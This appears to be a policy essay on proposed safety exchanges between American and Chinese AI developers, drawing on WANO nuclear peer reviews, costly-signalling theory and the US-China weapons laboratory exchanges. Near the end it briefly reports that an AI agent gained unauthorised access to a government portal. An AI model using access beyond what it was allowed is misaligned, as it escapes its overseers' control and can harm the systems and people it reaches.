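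The arrangement let the review go ahead before the reactor started up. It also gave Chinese companies practice in reviewing one another by WANO's methods, which could be useful. But a reviewer on site can leave the planned route, notice a badly labelled valve and ask the nearest technician about it. The remote experts depended on colleagues from Chinese companies to do this, and one of those companies was the plant's largest owner. A foreign government that doubted the owner's honesty would have had little reason to be reassured by the review, and the same problem would arise with a remote review of an AI developer.

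The Moscow Centre resumed in-person visits when it could. At Novovoronezh seven months later, the team leader was glad that the long-awaited review had taken place in person.

### Ukraine's operators leave the Moscow Centre

Ukraine's plants had belonged to the Moscow Centre since WANO was founded in 1989. Their operator, the state company Energoatom, had begun to move away from the centre before the full-scale invasion. In October 2019, Energoatom signed a memorandum under which the Paris Centre would handle all its peer reviews from 2022. The chairman of the Moscow Centre also signed it.

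Russian troops took control of the Zaporizhzhia plant in early March 2022. On 31 March, WANO's board approved Energoatom's request to transfer the company and all its plants to the Paris Centre, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The transfer formally included the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, although the Russian army held the site.

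The Chernobyl plant, whose reactors no longer run, is a separate member and left the Moscow Centre a few months later. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) says that the plant received formal approval for the permanent change on 6 July. The plant's management said that the invasion and the Russian seizure of the site had made any future in the Moscow Centre impossible. It also cited the centre's failure to issue a statement condemning Russia's actions at Ukraine's nuclear plants, and called this silence "the last argument" for a complete break.

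Both members stayed in WANO. The Chernobyl plant's management said it would continue to take part in exchanges of experts and share its experience. They could stay because WANO has several centres and operators don't have to belong to the nearest one. If Moscow had been WANO's only office, or if each member had had to use the nearest one, the Ukrainians would have had to choose between working through Moscow and leaving WANO. Anyone designing an exchange for AI developers could easily copy this feature by letting a company that falls out with one host continue through another.

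The departures did, however, end Ukrainian participation in reviews of Russian plants. Of all the reviewers, Ukrainians had the strongest reason to be suspicious of the Russian state. They also knew the technology well, since Ukraine runs reactors of Soviet design. Replacements with both qualities would be hard to find.

### WANO and Zaporizhzhia

Shelling damaged the Zaporizhzhia plant during 2022, and the plant at times lost its outside power supply. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. The Ukrainian staff were still running the plant under Russian occupation, in very bad conditions for careful work.

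WANO first backed the IAEA's demands for a protection zone around the plant and an end to all shelling in the area, Interfax-Ukraine's *WANO supports IAEA initiative to create safety zone at ZNPP* (2022) reported on 12 September. WANO also called for action to let the workers do their jobs without interference and to keep their families safe.

In early October, President Vladimir Putin issued a decree transferring the plant to Russian control, which Ukraine called null and void. WANO's members were meeting in Prague that month, and its governing board drew up a resolution there. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*, the board warned that conditions at the plant threatened, or could soon threaten, the operator's ability to work safely. It called for every effort to prevent interference with the operator's work. It also resolved to maintain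 WANO's unity and ensure that no member's plant became isolated from the industry.

The resolution did not get reviewers into the plant. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said that WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review at once, but could not send a team until it was sure they would be safe. WANO's London office was looking into what other help it could give. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had visited the plant in September and was holding talks with both presidents over the protection zone. He could ask the governments for safe passage because he represented an organisation of governments. WANO had expertise to offer but lacked that standing, and in practice it had to wait for the IAEA's diplomacy.

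At its next general meeting, in Abu Dhabi, WANO widened the promise. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'* quotes a resolution offering "focused support" to Zaporizhzhia, Kursk and other nuclear facilities near military operations, as far as they need it to operate safely. The offer thus covered a Ukrainian plant under Russian occupation and a plant inside Russia. The passages World Nuclear News quotes from the two resolutions do not blame anyone for the danger at either plant.

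This neutrality has a drawback, as the complaint from Chernobyl shows. But WANO would have found it hard to condemn Russia and keep Rosenergoatom, whose head sits on its board. Expelling Rosenergoatom would have left the operator of 36 reactors outside the system. Staying neutral is defensible on safety grounds, since an accident at any of those reactors would also hurt the operators that had voted to expel it.

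### Reviews of Russian plants since 2022

The reviews continued despite the war and Western sanctions on Russia. In September 2024 Atommedia (2024), the Russian nuclear industry's press service, reported that experts from the Moscow Centre had spent three weeks examining ten areas of work at the Leningrad plant, partly on site and partly remotely. This was the third round of WANO's enhanced monitoring there since 2023. The team's leader, Dmitry Almikeev, said that Russian plants have a traditional peer review every four years, while the monitoring can take place up to four times a year. A deputy chief engineer said that repair work had improved over the previous six months but that engineering support and equipment reliability still needed attention.

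The reviewers whose nationalities are public came mostly from countries friendly to Russia. Atommedia's *WANO peer review mission to the world’s only floating nuclear power plant* reports that after a 2022 review of Russia's floating plant in the Arctic, Chinese and Russian experts went back to check on the corrections. Thirteen experts carried out the plant's next full review over two weeks in 2026. Atommedia's *The World’s Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant Completes Scheduled WANO Moscow Center Peer Review* mentions a Chinese representative, who took part in a separate review at the plant's St Petersburg subdivision. Belarusian NPP (2026) reported in August that its specialists had also served on a Moscow Centre review.

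Chinese staff now lead some of the Moscow Centre's review work. Atommedia's *Scheduled stage of WANO pre-startup peer review* describes how Tingkui Wang of China led the centre's team at Akkuyu, the plant that Rosatom is building in Turkey, as it watched control-room operators deal with three simulated scenarios. The centre also brings together some countries that have poor relations. In April 2026 plants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus sent staff to a three-day meeting at Novovoronezh, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*. Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought on their disputed border six years earlier. But the meeting was about keeping repair documents up to date, which hardly required anyone to reveal a weakness.

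The Hungarians, Czechs and Romanians on the Kursk team do not appear in these later accounts. The accounts are too incomplete to prove that they stopped coming, though it would not be surprising if they had.

The IAEA's official reviews also continued. An IAEA team visited Novovoronezh from 13 to 30 January 2025 at the Russian government's request. Atommedia's *IAEA experts reviewed the operational safety of Units 4 and 6* reports 12 international experts, from Britain, France, China, Iran, Brazil, Belarus and South Africa. IAEA (2025) lists outside experts from all of these countries except Britain and France, plus four IAEA staff, so the British and French members were probably agency employees rather than people on loan from plants in those countries. The team made four recommendations and cited the plant's accident management as a model for others.

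WANO's membership, criteria and review cycle have therefore survived a war between two countries whose operators both belong to it. This may be most of what matters for the safety of Russian plants, because a Chinese or Belarusian shift manager can spot a poor handover as well as a Ukrainian can. Governments hostile to Russia never received the reports, but they have lost more, because before 2022 they could suppose that some of the reviewers in Russian plants had no wish to cover up for Moscow.

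## What an exchange can show a rival government

An exchange between AI developers could aim to make accidents less likely, to convince the rival government that a developer takes safety seriously, or to convince it that the developer's country is not seeking a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI so large that nobody could resist it. The organisers should choose one of these aims before they invite anyone.

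WANO works only on preventing accidents, which it can do while keeping its reports confidential. Convincing officials that a developer is careful is harder, because some evidence has to reach them. A company can supply that evidence, for instance by showing what it tests before a release and what happened the last time a test went badly. It is less able to show whether its country is seeking a decisive advantage, because that depends on the government's intentions and on everything the country is building, including projects that no company controls.

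Achieving one aim can also make another harder to achieve. More dependable models would cause fewer accidents, but they would also be more useful to the army of the developer's country.

### Costly signals

The usual theory of how rivals reassure each other comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he asked how two states that would both prefer to cooperate can learn this about each other. A state that planned to cheat would also say it wanted to cooperate, so a state has to do something that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s, often made without waiting for the West to match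 them, eventually reassured even very suspicious observers.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that accepts a review. Suppose officials in Washington think there is a 0.5 chance that a Chinese developer is cautious and a 0.5 chance that it is reckless. They guess that a cautious developer would accept a certain kind of visit with probability 0.9, and a reckless one with probability 0.6. If the developer accepts, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is cautious:

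(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The officials have learned very little, because most reckless developers would have accepted too. If the visit were so demanding that only one in five reckless developers would agree to it, acceptance would raise the estimate to 0.82.

| Kind of visit | Cautious developers accept | Reckless developers accept | Estimate after acceptance | Estimate after refusal |
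|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, on the host's terms | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Demanding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Demanding, and risky for a cautious host too | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for AI, since a careful company might turn down a demanding review to protect its trade secrets. Acceptance would still reassure officials more than an easy visit would, but they would have less reason to take a refusal as a sign of guilt.

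How far a visit should shift officials' beliefs depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. An easy visit multiplies the odds that the developer is cautious by 1.5, and a demanding one by 4.5. Four easy visits would raise the odds slightly more than one demanding visit if each provided independent evidence, but a developer that can stage one visit can stage four. Officials who initially put the probability that the developer is cautious at 0.2 would move only to 0.27 after an easy visit and to 0.53 after a demanding one.

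Nobody knows the true acceptance rates for any AI developer, but someone judging a proposal can still use the exercise to ask what a reckless company would have to fear from the exchange. Such a company has very little to fear if the host chooses the rooms, the documents and the people. It has more to fear if the visitors can pick which test records to read, talk to junior staff without a manager present, and come back later to see whether anything has changed. The Soviet inspectors told their American visitors about the failed pump tests at Zaporizhzhia, which a stage-managed tour would have left out.

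*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) restates Kydd's model with simple payoffs and tests it on people. Each player is benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A benign player gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if it cooperates alone. For a hostile player the first two payoffs are swapped, so it does best by exploiting the other side. A benign player's trust, *t*, is its estimate of the chance that the other player is benign too. If hostile players never cooperate and benign ones do, a benign player expects 3*t* − 1 from cooperating and *t* from holding back. It should therefore cooperate in a single round only if *t* is at least 0.5.

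In Kydd's version the players play two rounds, and the first is worth α times as much as the second. A hostile player may cooperate in the first round so that it can cheat in the second, when more is at stake. Its expected payoff over both rounds is α(2*t* − 1) + 2*t* if it waits and 2α*t* if it cheats at once, so it cheats in the first round only if α is greater than 2*t*. A benign player with *t* below 0.5 will risk cooperating in the first round if α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When α is between these limits, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so each side learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

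Kydd concluded that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. That is true here, but the range of suitable first steps can be very narrow. With trust of one third, the first round can be worth between about 0.67 and 2 times the second. With trust of 0.1, it must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second. Two very suspicious governments would be unlikely to arrange a first exchange within that range, particularly because neither knows exactly how suspicious the other is.

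The experiment supports this caution. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money, and collected 8,046 observations. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth least, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. These figures happen to be close to the example's 0.60 and 0.82. Pairs of benign players did best at middling stakes, as the theory predicts, but cooperated much less often than predicted. When they began with low trust, they failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar or so are a poor stand-in for security officials, though there is no obvious reason to expect officials to be more trusting.

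*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which a state can reassure a rival without a sacrifice this large, just by keeping up a cooperative public line, apparently because hiding a hostile policy is burdensome too. A developer that ran one set of safety practices for visitors and another for itself would also have to keep its staff quiet. This gives even a modest exchange some value if it continues for years and involves many employees, but it adds little to the value of a single visit.

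### The exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The United States and China have already tried technical exchanges between institutions even more sensitive than AI companies. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997 and helped arrange its contacts with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear warheads. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) is his first-hand account. He believes the exchanges were right and that American politicians wrecked them, so he is not a neutral witness, but he also reports much that a critic of the exchanges could use.

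The contacts grew out of ordinary scientific visits in the late 1970s. The Chinese side was open. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site in 1982. Agnew was the first Westerner to see it. Five more Americans went in June 1990. When Chinese weapons scientists came to the United States in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, and the US Department of Energy refused.

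Opening Lop Nur looks like a costly signal in Kydd's sense, since China was showing a rival's weapons experts one of its most secret places. It was good evidence that the Chinese scientists wanted a working relationship, but much weaker evidence about what China meant to do with its weapons.

Hecker and four colleagues visited CAEP's headquarters in Mianyang in the first week of October 1994. The two sides gave each other talks on subjects from shock waves to environmental clean-up. Hecker found his hosts candid, and they told him that they wanted to carry out a few more nuclear tests before China signed a test-ban treaty. They did not mention that one was due that week, and Hecker learned of it only after CAEP had exploded the device at Lop Nur on 7 October. The test was meant to prove the principles of a new generation of warheads, which would later allow China to put several on one missile.

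The Americans learned something about safety. Hecker's team had concluded from earlier contacts that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. In Mianyang, the visitors saw nothing to contradict their hosts' claim of a good safety record. But CAEP appeared to regulate and inspect itself, and a week of friendly tours would not have revealed much.

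The official programme began that year. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, traces it to a July 1994 request from Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, to the Department of Energy. The State Department soon limited the first work to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, and the laboratories had to clear their contacts with a group of officials from six departments and agencies. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how to guard and track nuclear material. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the weapons scientists because of the State Department's limits, but the work on guarding nuclear material was the part that later survived.

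In 1998 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, began investigating whether American satellite companies had given missile technology to China, and it later extended the investigation to the weapons laboratories. The public version of the committee's report, released on 25 May 1999, charged that China had obtained classified information on seven types of American warhead and that Chinese agents had penetrated the laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*. The Los Angeles Times' *Spying by China Ongoing in U.S., Panel Chief Says* reported that Cox blamed visitors as well as agents.

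The Congressional Research Service's *China* cites an April 1999 assessment by American intelligence agencies, which confirmed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its work on future weapons. But it is far from clear that the exchanges played any part. A Chinese informant gave the CIA the evidence of the theft in 1995, before the programme held its first workshop, so the workshops and joint projects cannot have been the source, although the earlier visits might have been.

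The committee's critics soon made the case for the exchanges. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) devoted a chapter of their assessment, *The Cox Committee Report*, to the programme. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* states that elaborate controls had been in place from the start, and that the benefits to American security had only just begun when the programme stopped. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee had not tried to weigh what the United States gained from scientific contact against what it lost. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence, also urged a proper assessment of the contacts and noted their possible value for safety.

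These arguments did not save the programme. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to restart the exchanges in 2004, he learned that the general in charge of China's warhead programme wanted a letter from the department stating that the past cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Chinese scientists had reason to insist, because much of the public had believed the espionage charges and now thought that the country's famous bomb designers had copied their work.

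To guard against this, AI developers could ask both governments to confirm in writing, before the first visit, that the exchange is lawful and to state what each expects to gain from it. Officials would find such a document much easier to sign at the start than after a scandal.

The exchanges were most successful at reducing physical dangers. Work with China's civilian institutes resumed in the 2000s, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. Hecker is less sure how much China's weapons complex adopted from the exchanges, because the Americans had lost direct contact with it. The exchanges gave American officials little lasting insight into China's intentions. China has since expanded its arsenal from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600. The Nuclear Threat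 Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official contact on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). Private experts from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

### When states share safety technology with rivals

Agnew returned from Lop Nur with a request from his Chinese hosts for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, because an unauthorised Chinese launch would have been bad for the United States.

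*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), an article by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American efforts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that the outcome depends partly on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea by describing it, even to an enemy. More complex methods depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside someone who already has it. Sharing these methods takes long contact between specialists, who must trust each other enough to talk about how their own systems work.

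According to Hecker's history, by July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn how to measure and account for nuclear material. They probably learned more there than they could have from a manual, and they went on to build the core of China's safeguards system.

But four countries are too few to settle the question. American and Russian weapons scientists trusted each other in the 1990s, but Russia was also short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington. Good relations between the governments may have produced both the trust and the sharing.

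If Ding is right, AI developers would need to work together in person for weeks or months to teach each other how to run safety tests well, interpret a strange result and decide when to stop. Long stays are the kind of visit security officials are most likely to oppose. A visit to hand over a list of tests would achieve little, because developers can publish the list without meeting.

### Secret programmes and intelligence gathering

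A sceptic in either government could object that a company cannot speak for its country's army, or for a secret programme it may not know about. The October 1994 test strongly supports this objection. CAEP was itself the weapons laboratory, and its director was sitting with the American visitors, who still did not learn what the laboratory was doing that week. An AI company would know much less about what its country's armed forces were doing.

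The possibility of a secret programme limits how much a review of one company can reassure a rival government. Suppose a demanding review leaves Washington 82% confident that a Chinese developer is cautious, but Washington also sees a 40% chance that China has a reckless secret programme elsewhere. If the two are unrelated, the probability that the developer is cautious and there is no such programme is 0.82 × 0.6, or about 49%. Even a perfect review of the company could not raise that probability above 60%.

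Defenders of an exchange should concede that a review of a company does not show what the country's army is doing. The review can still tell a rival government something about the company, which matters because an accident at a leading company would be dangerous whatever the army does. But defenders should not present the review as evidence of the country's peaceful intentions. If a secret programme then came to light, people would conclude that the review had been a fraud, even if every finding was correct.

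In 1994 Yang Fujia advised Hecker to come to CAEP either as a scientist or as an official. "No mixing," he added. As a scientist, Hecker could deal with CAEP's director, who could approve foreign visits himself as long as no foreign officials were involved. As an official, he had to go through the defence commission in Beijing. The scientific route made the visits much easier to arrange, but it meant that nobody at the meetings could commit China to anything.

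The other common objection is that visitors are there to spy, and sometimes they are. Three of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in 1990 had links to foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. Agnew went as a private citizen, picked up some rock cores and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Seismologists could use the cores to interpret the tremors from Chinese tests.

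A visit can reassure a government only if the government learns something from it. The rock cores made it easier for the United States to judge Chinese tests from a distance, which could have calmed American fears as easily as it increased them. The host should assume that everything visitors see will reach their government, and decide what it is willing for a rival to know. An exchange that only works if the visitors keep quiet at home is a bad idea, and it could not reassure their government.

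Hecker's account raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer, although he doesn't present it as an objection. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about warhead secrets than about how American laboratories worked, because good ways of running a laboratory outlast secrets, which soon go out of date. CAEP later rebuilt itself along American lines, with large experimental machines, powerful computers and its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Peer review conveys this kind of knowledge, so an exchange could keep every technical secret safe and still teach a rival how to run a better laboratory.

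The visits probably account for only a small part of China's advance. Chinese scientists also learned from American publications and from years of study at American universities, and CAEP worked with Russian weapons laboratories from 1992. After the Cox Report ended the American contacts in 1999, CAEP still became a modern laboratory, and the United States lost one of its few views of the programme.

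The weapons laboratories were also very unequal. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45, so the Chinese had more to learn. American and Chinese AI developers are much more evenly matched. Each would have more to gain from an exchange than Los Alamos did, but each could lose any lead it has more quickly.

### Whether developers share the danger of a rival's accident

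WANO's members help each other because they expect any serious reactor accident to hurt them all. If AI developers do not expect the same of a serious AI accident, an exchange will depend on pressure from governments.

A nuclear operator gains almost nothing from a foreign rival's accident, because electricity customers in Georgia would not switch supplier over a fault at Smolensk. AI developers, however, compete for many of the same customers. If one company's model deletes a client's files or leaks its data, the client may well move to another company, and rivals' salespeople will mention the incident for months.

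The condition for helping a rival can be put simply. Let *L* be what a developer would lose if its rival had an accident, *G* what it would gain, *d* the amount by which an exchange lowers the chance of the accident, and *C* what the exchange costs the developer, including any secrets it gives away. The exchange makes commercial sense if

*d* × (*L* − *G*) > *C*

For a nuclear operator, *G* is close to zero. For an AI developer, it could be larger than *L*, and then no exchange is worth holding, however little it costs. If a rival's accident would cost a developer $2 billion through stricter regulation (*L*) but bring in $3 billion from customers who left the rival (*G*), a developer that cared only about profit would let it happen. If the accident would instead cost $5 billion and bring in $1 billion, cutting its probability by one percentage point would be worth $40 million to the developer.

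Whether an accident at one AI developer helps or hurts its competitors depends on the kind of accident. A product failure that hurts one company's users mostly helps its competitors. An accident that turns the public against AI in general would hurt every developer, though perhaps not equally in both countries. After a serious accident in China, American companies could tell their customers that it showed the risk of buying Chinese products, and Chinese companies could do the same after an accident in the United States.

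The nuclear comparison works best for accidents that spread by themselves. If a model broke into widely used software, or thieves stole a model capable of doing so, the damage would reach the other country's banks and hospitals regardless of who had trained the model. Developers in both countries use much of the same software, so they could be among the victims. Their governments would also have a reason to care that was unrelated to market share.

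Governments have mixed motives as well. A nuclear accident in Russia does not bring the United States closer to a decisive advantage, but an accident that closed a leading Chinese AI laboratory for six months might. An American official who believed the race was close could welcome such an accident, at least if the harm stayed in China, and would have no reason to send American engineers to prevent it. The motive to help prevent a rival's accidents is therefore weakest among the people most worried about losing the race, whom an exchange would most need to reassure.

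AI developers have had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but people can change their minds without one. When Hecker began raising nuclear terrorism with his Chinese colleagues in 2004, they told him it was a problem for other countries. They agreed that China should do more only after several visits, and after workshops on the attacks of 11 September and on nuclear material left behind at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. By then Beijing was preparing to host the Olympics, which gave them a deadline.

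## The political mandate from US–Chinese AI talks

No published agreement between the American and Chinese governments authorises AI developers to visit one another's laboratories or test one another's unreleased models. Since May 2026 the two governments have agreed to hold talks between officials on AI and to set up a channel for officials to communicate about AI incidents. American officials have also floated two ideas closer to an exchange between developers, but neither has become a published plan.

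This mandate is easy to overstate, because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have so far agreed on very little about AI safety. A company lawyer or security official who hears of their agreement will ask exactly what it covers.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

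The delegations were less lopsided on paper. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists Chinese officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator, alongside diplomats. The two American leaders, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, held policy posts. But according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the more technical agencies only supported it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks, like earlier ones on climate, partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. Washington wanted a specialised channel for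 managing the risks of AI.

The two sides also wanted to discuss different things. The Americans focused on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries. Some Americans complained privately that the discussion never seriously addressed the risks of frontier models.

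Sending more engineers would have solved only part of this problem. They could have compared ways of testing models, but American engineers could not have offered the relief from chip controls that the Chinese government wanted.

Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this agreement, though the leaders might have reached it without them. Meanwhile, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The Geneva talks ended with the change of administration in Washington, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to how they were staffed. Developers have an advantage here because their engineers keep their jobs when the president changes.

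### The agreement in Beijing and the "police themselves" proposal

The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the talks until the spring of 2026. Geopolitechs credits the change largely to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software and reportedly turn them into working attacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind Mythos. If he was right, controls on American companies alone would soon stop working, because criminals could get the same capability from a Chinese model.

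When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

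Bessent's aim would justify a visit to compare how developers protect unreleased models from theft. It fits less well with the business of Chinese developers that publish open-weight models, which anyone, including criminals, can download. Such a company might reasonably suspect that talks about proliferation would end with a request to stop publishing.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy, told Reuters in July that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem but might settle basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model.

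In early September, Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report, cited an anonymous source who said Washington had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This more ambitious idea is the only reported government proposal that gives developers in both countries a joint task.

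The proposal is much weaker than peer review, because a developer that polices itself watches only its own models and customers. Two developers could share information about an attack, such as the attackers' methods, without visiting each other's offices. Sharing would still help an organiser, because staff at each company would learn whom to call at the other. But a single anonymous source does not establish a political mandate, and the statements both governments published later that month do not take up the idea in their passages on AI.

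### The New York meeting and the September texts

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 20 September. Afterwards he said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. China's official news agency reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

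Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, and said it took place under their existing arrangement for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Geneva, China's foreign ministry had led the Chinese side, opposite the National Security Council and the State Department. In New York the leading figures were the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier who was also negotiating on trade. They can bargain over more issues than the officials in Geneva could, but neither runs an agency whose main work is testing AI models.

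Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results on 26 September. The White House's account is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from that account alongside the one from China's cabinet, the State Council.

| | White House | State Council |
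|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). However, the State Council's text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both use "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless while both governments mean the same thing. It could cause trouble in an emergency, because many people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable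 than humans. An official who did not want to report an incident could argue that it did not count because an ordinary model had caused it.

Neither passage mentions companies, visits or testing. They commit the governments to exchange views and open a line of communication, and they set a date for only one further meeting.

The incident channel is also vague. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

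In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. It is unclear from the published texts whether Washington should report a similar incident to Beijing, or whether it would matter if the portal were Chinese. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A quick call could prevent that, but only if the developer had promptly told its own government about the malfunction. The channel does not require developers to talk to each other.

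Trump's public remarks weaken the mandate further. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts Trump's rejection of controls with Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposal for a formal channel. Officials could therefore quote the administration both for and against an exchange between developers.

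China's position is friendlier in tone. Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". A few days after the visit, a spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the government dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The offer concerned talks between governments, so a Chinese company could not take it as permission to invite American engineers.

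Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) thought the small steps were worthwhile. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders. It is too early to tell whether the dialogue can do this.

### The Shenzhen summit and the November exchange

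In October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before that meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

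This is the best sentence an organiser can cite, because it comes from the official who leads the American side and covers practices that a peer review would examine. But Bessent was describing what he expected from a dialogue between governments, and he does not mention companies in the quoted remarks. The American government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it could exchange methods with a Chinese counterpart without involving developers. That would be a pity, because developers do much of the testing before release and know where it goes wrong.

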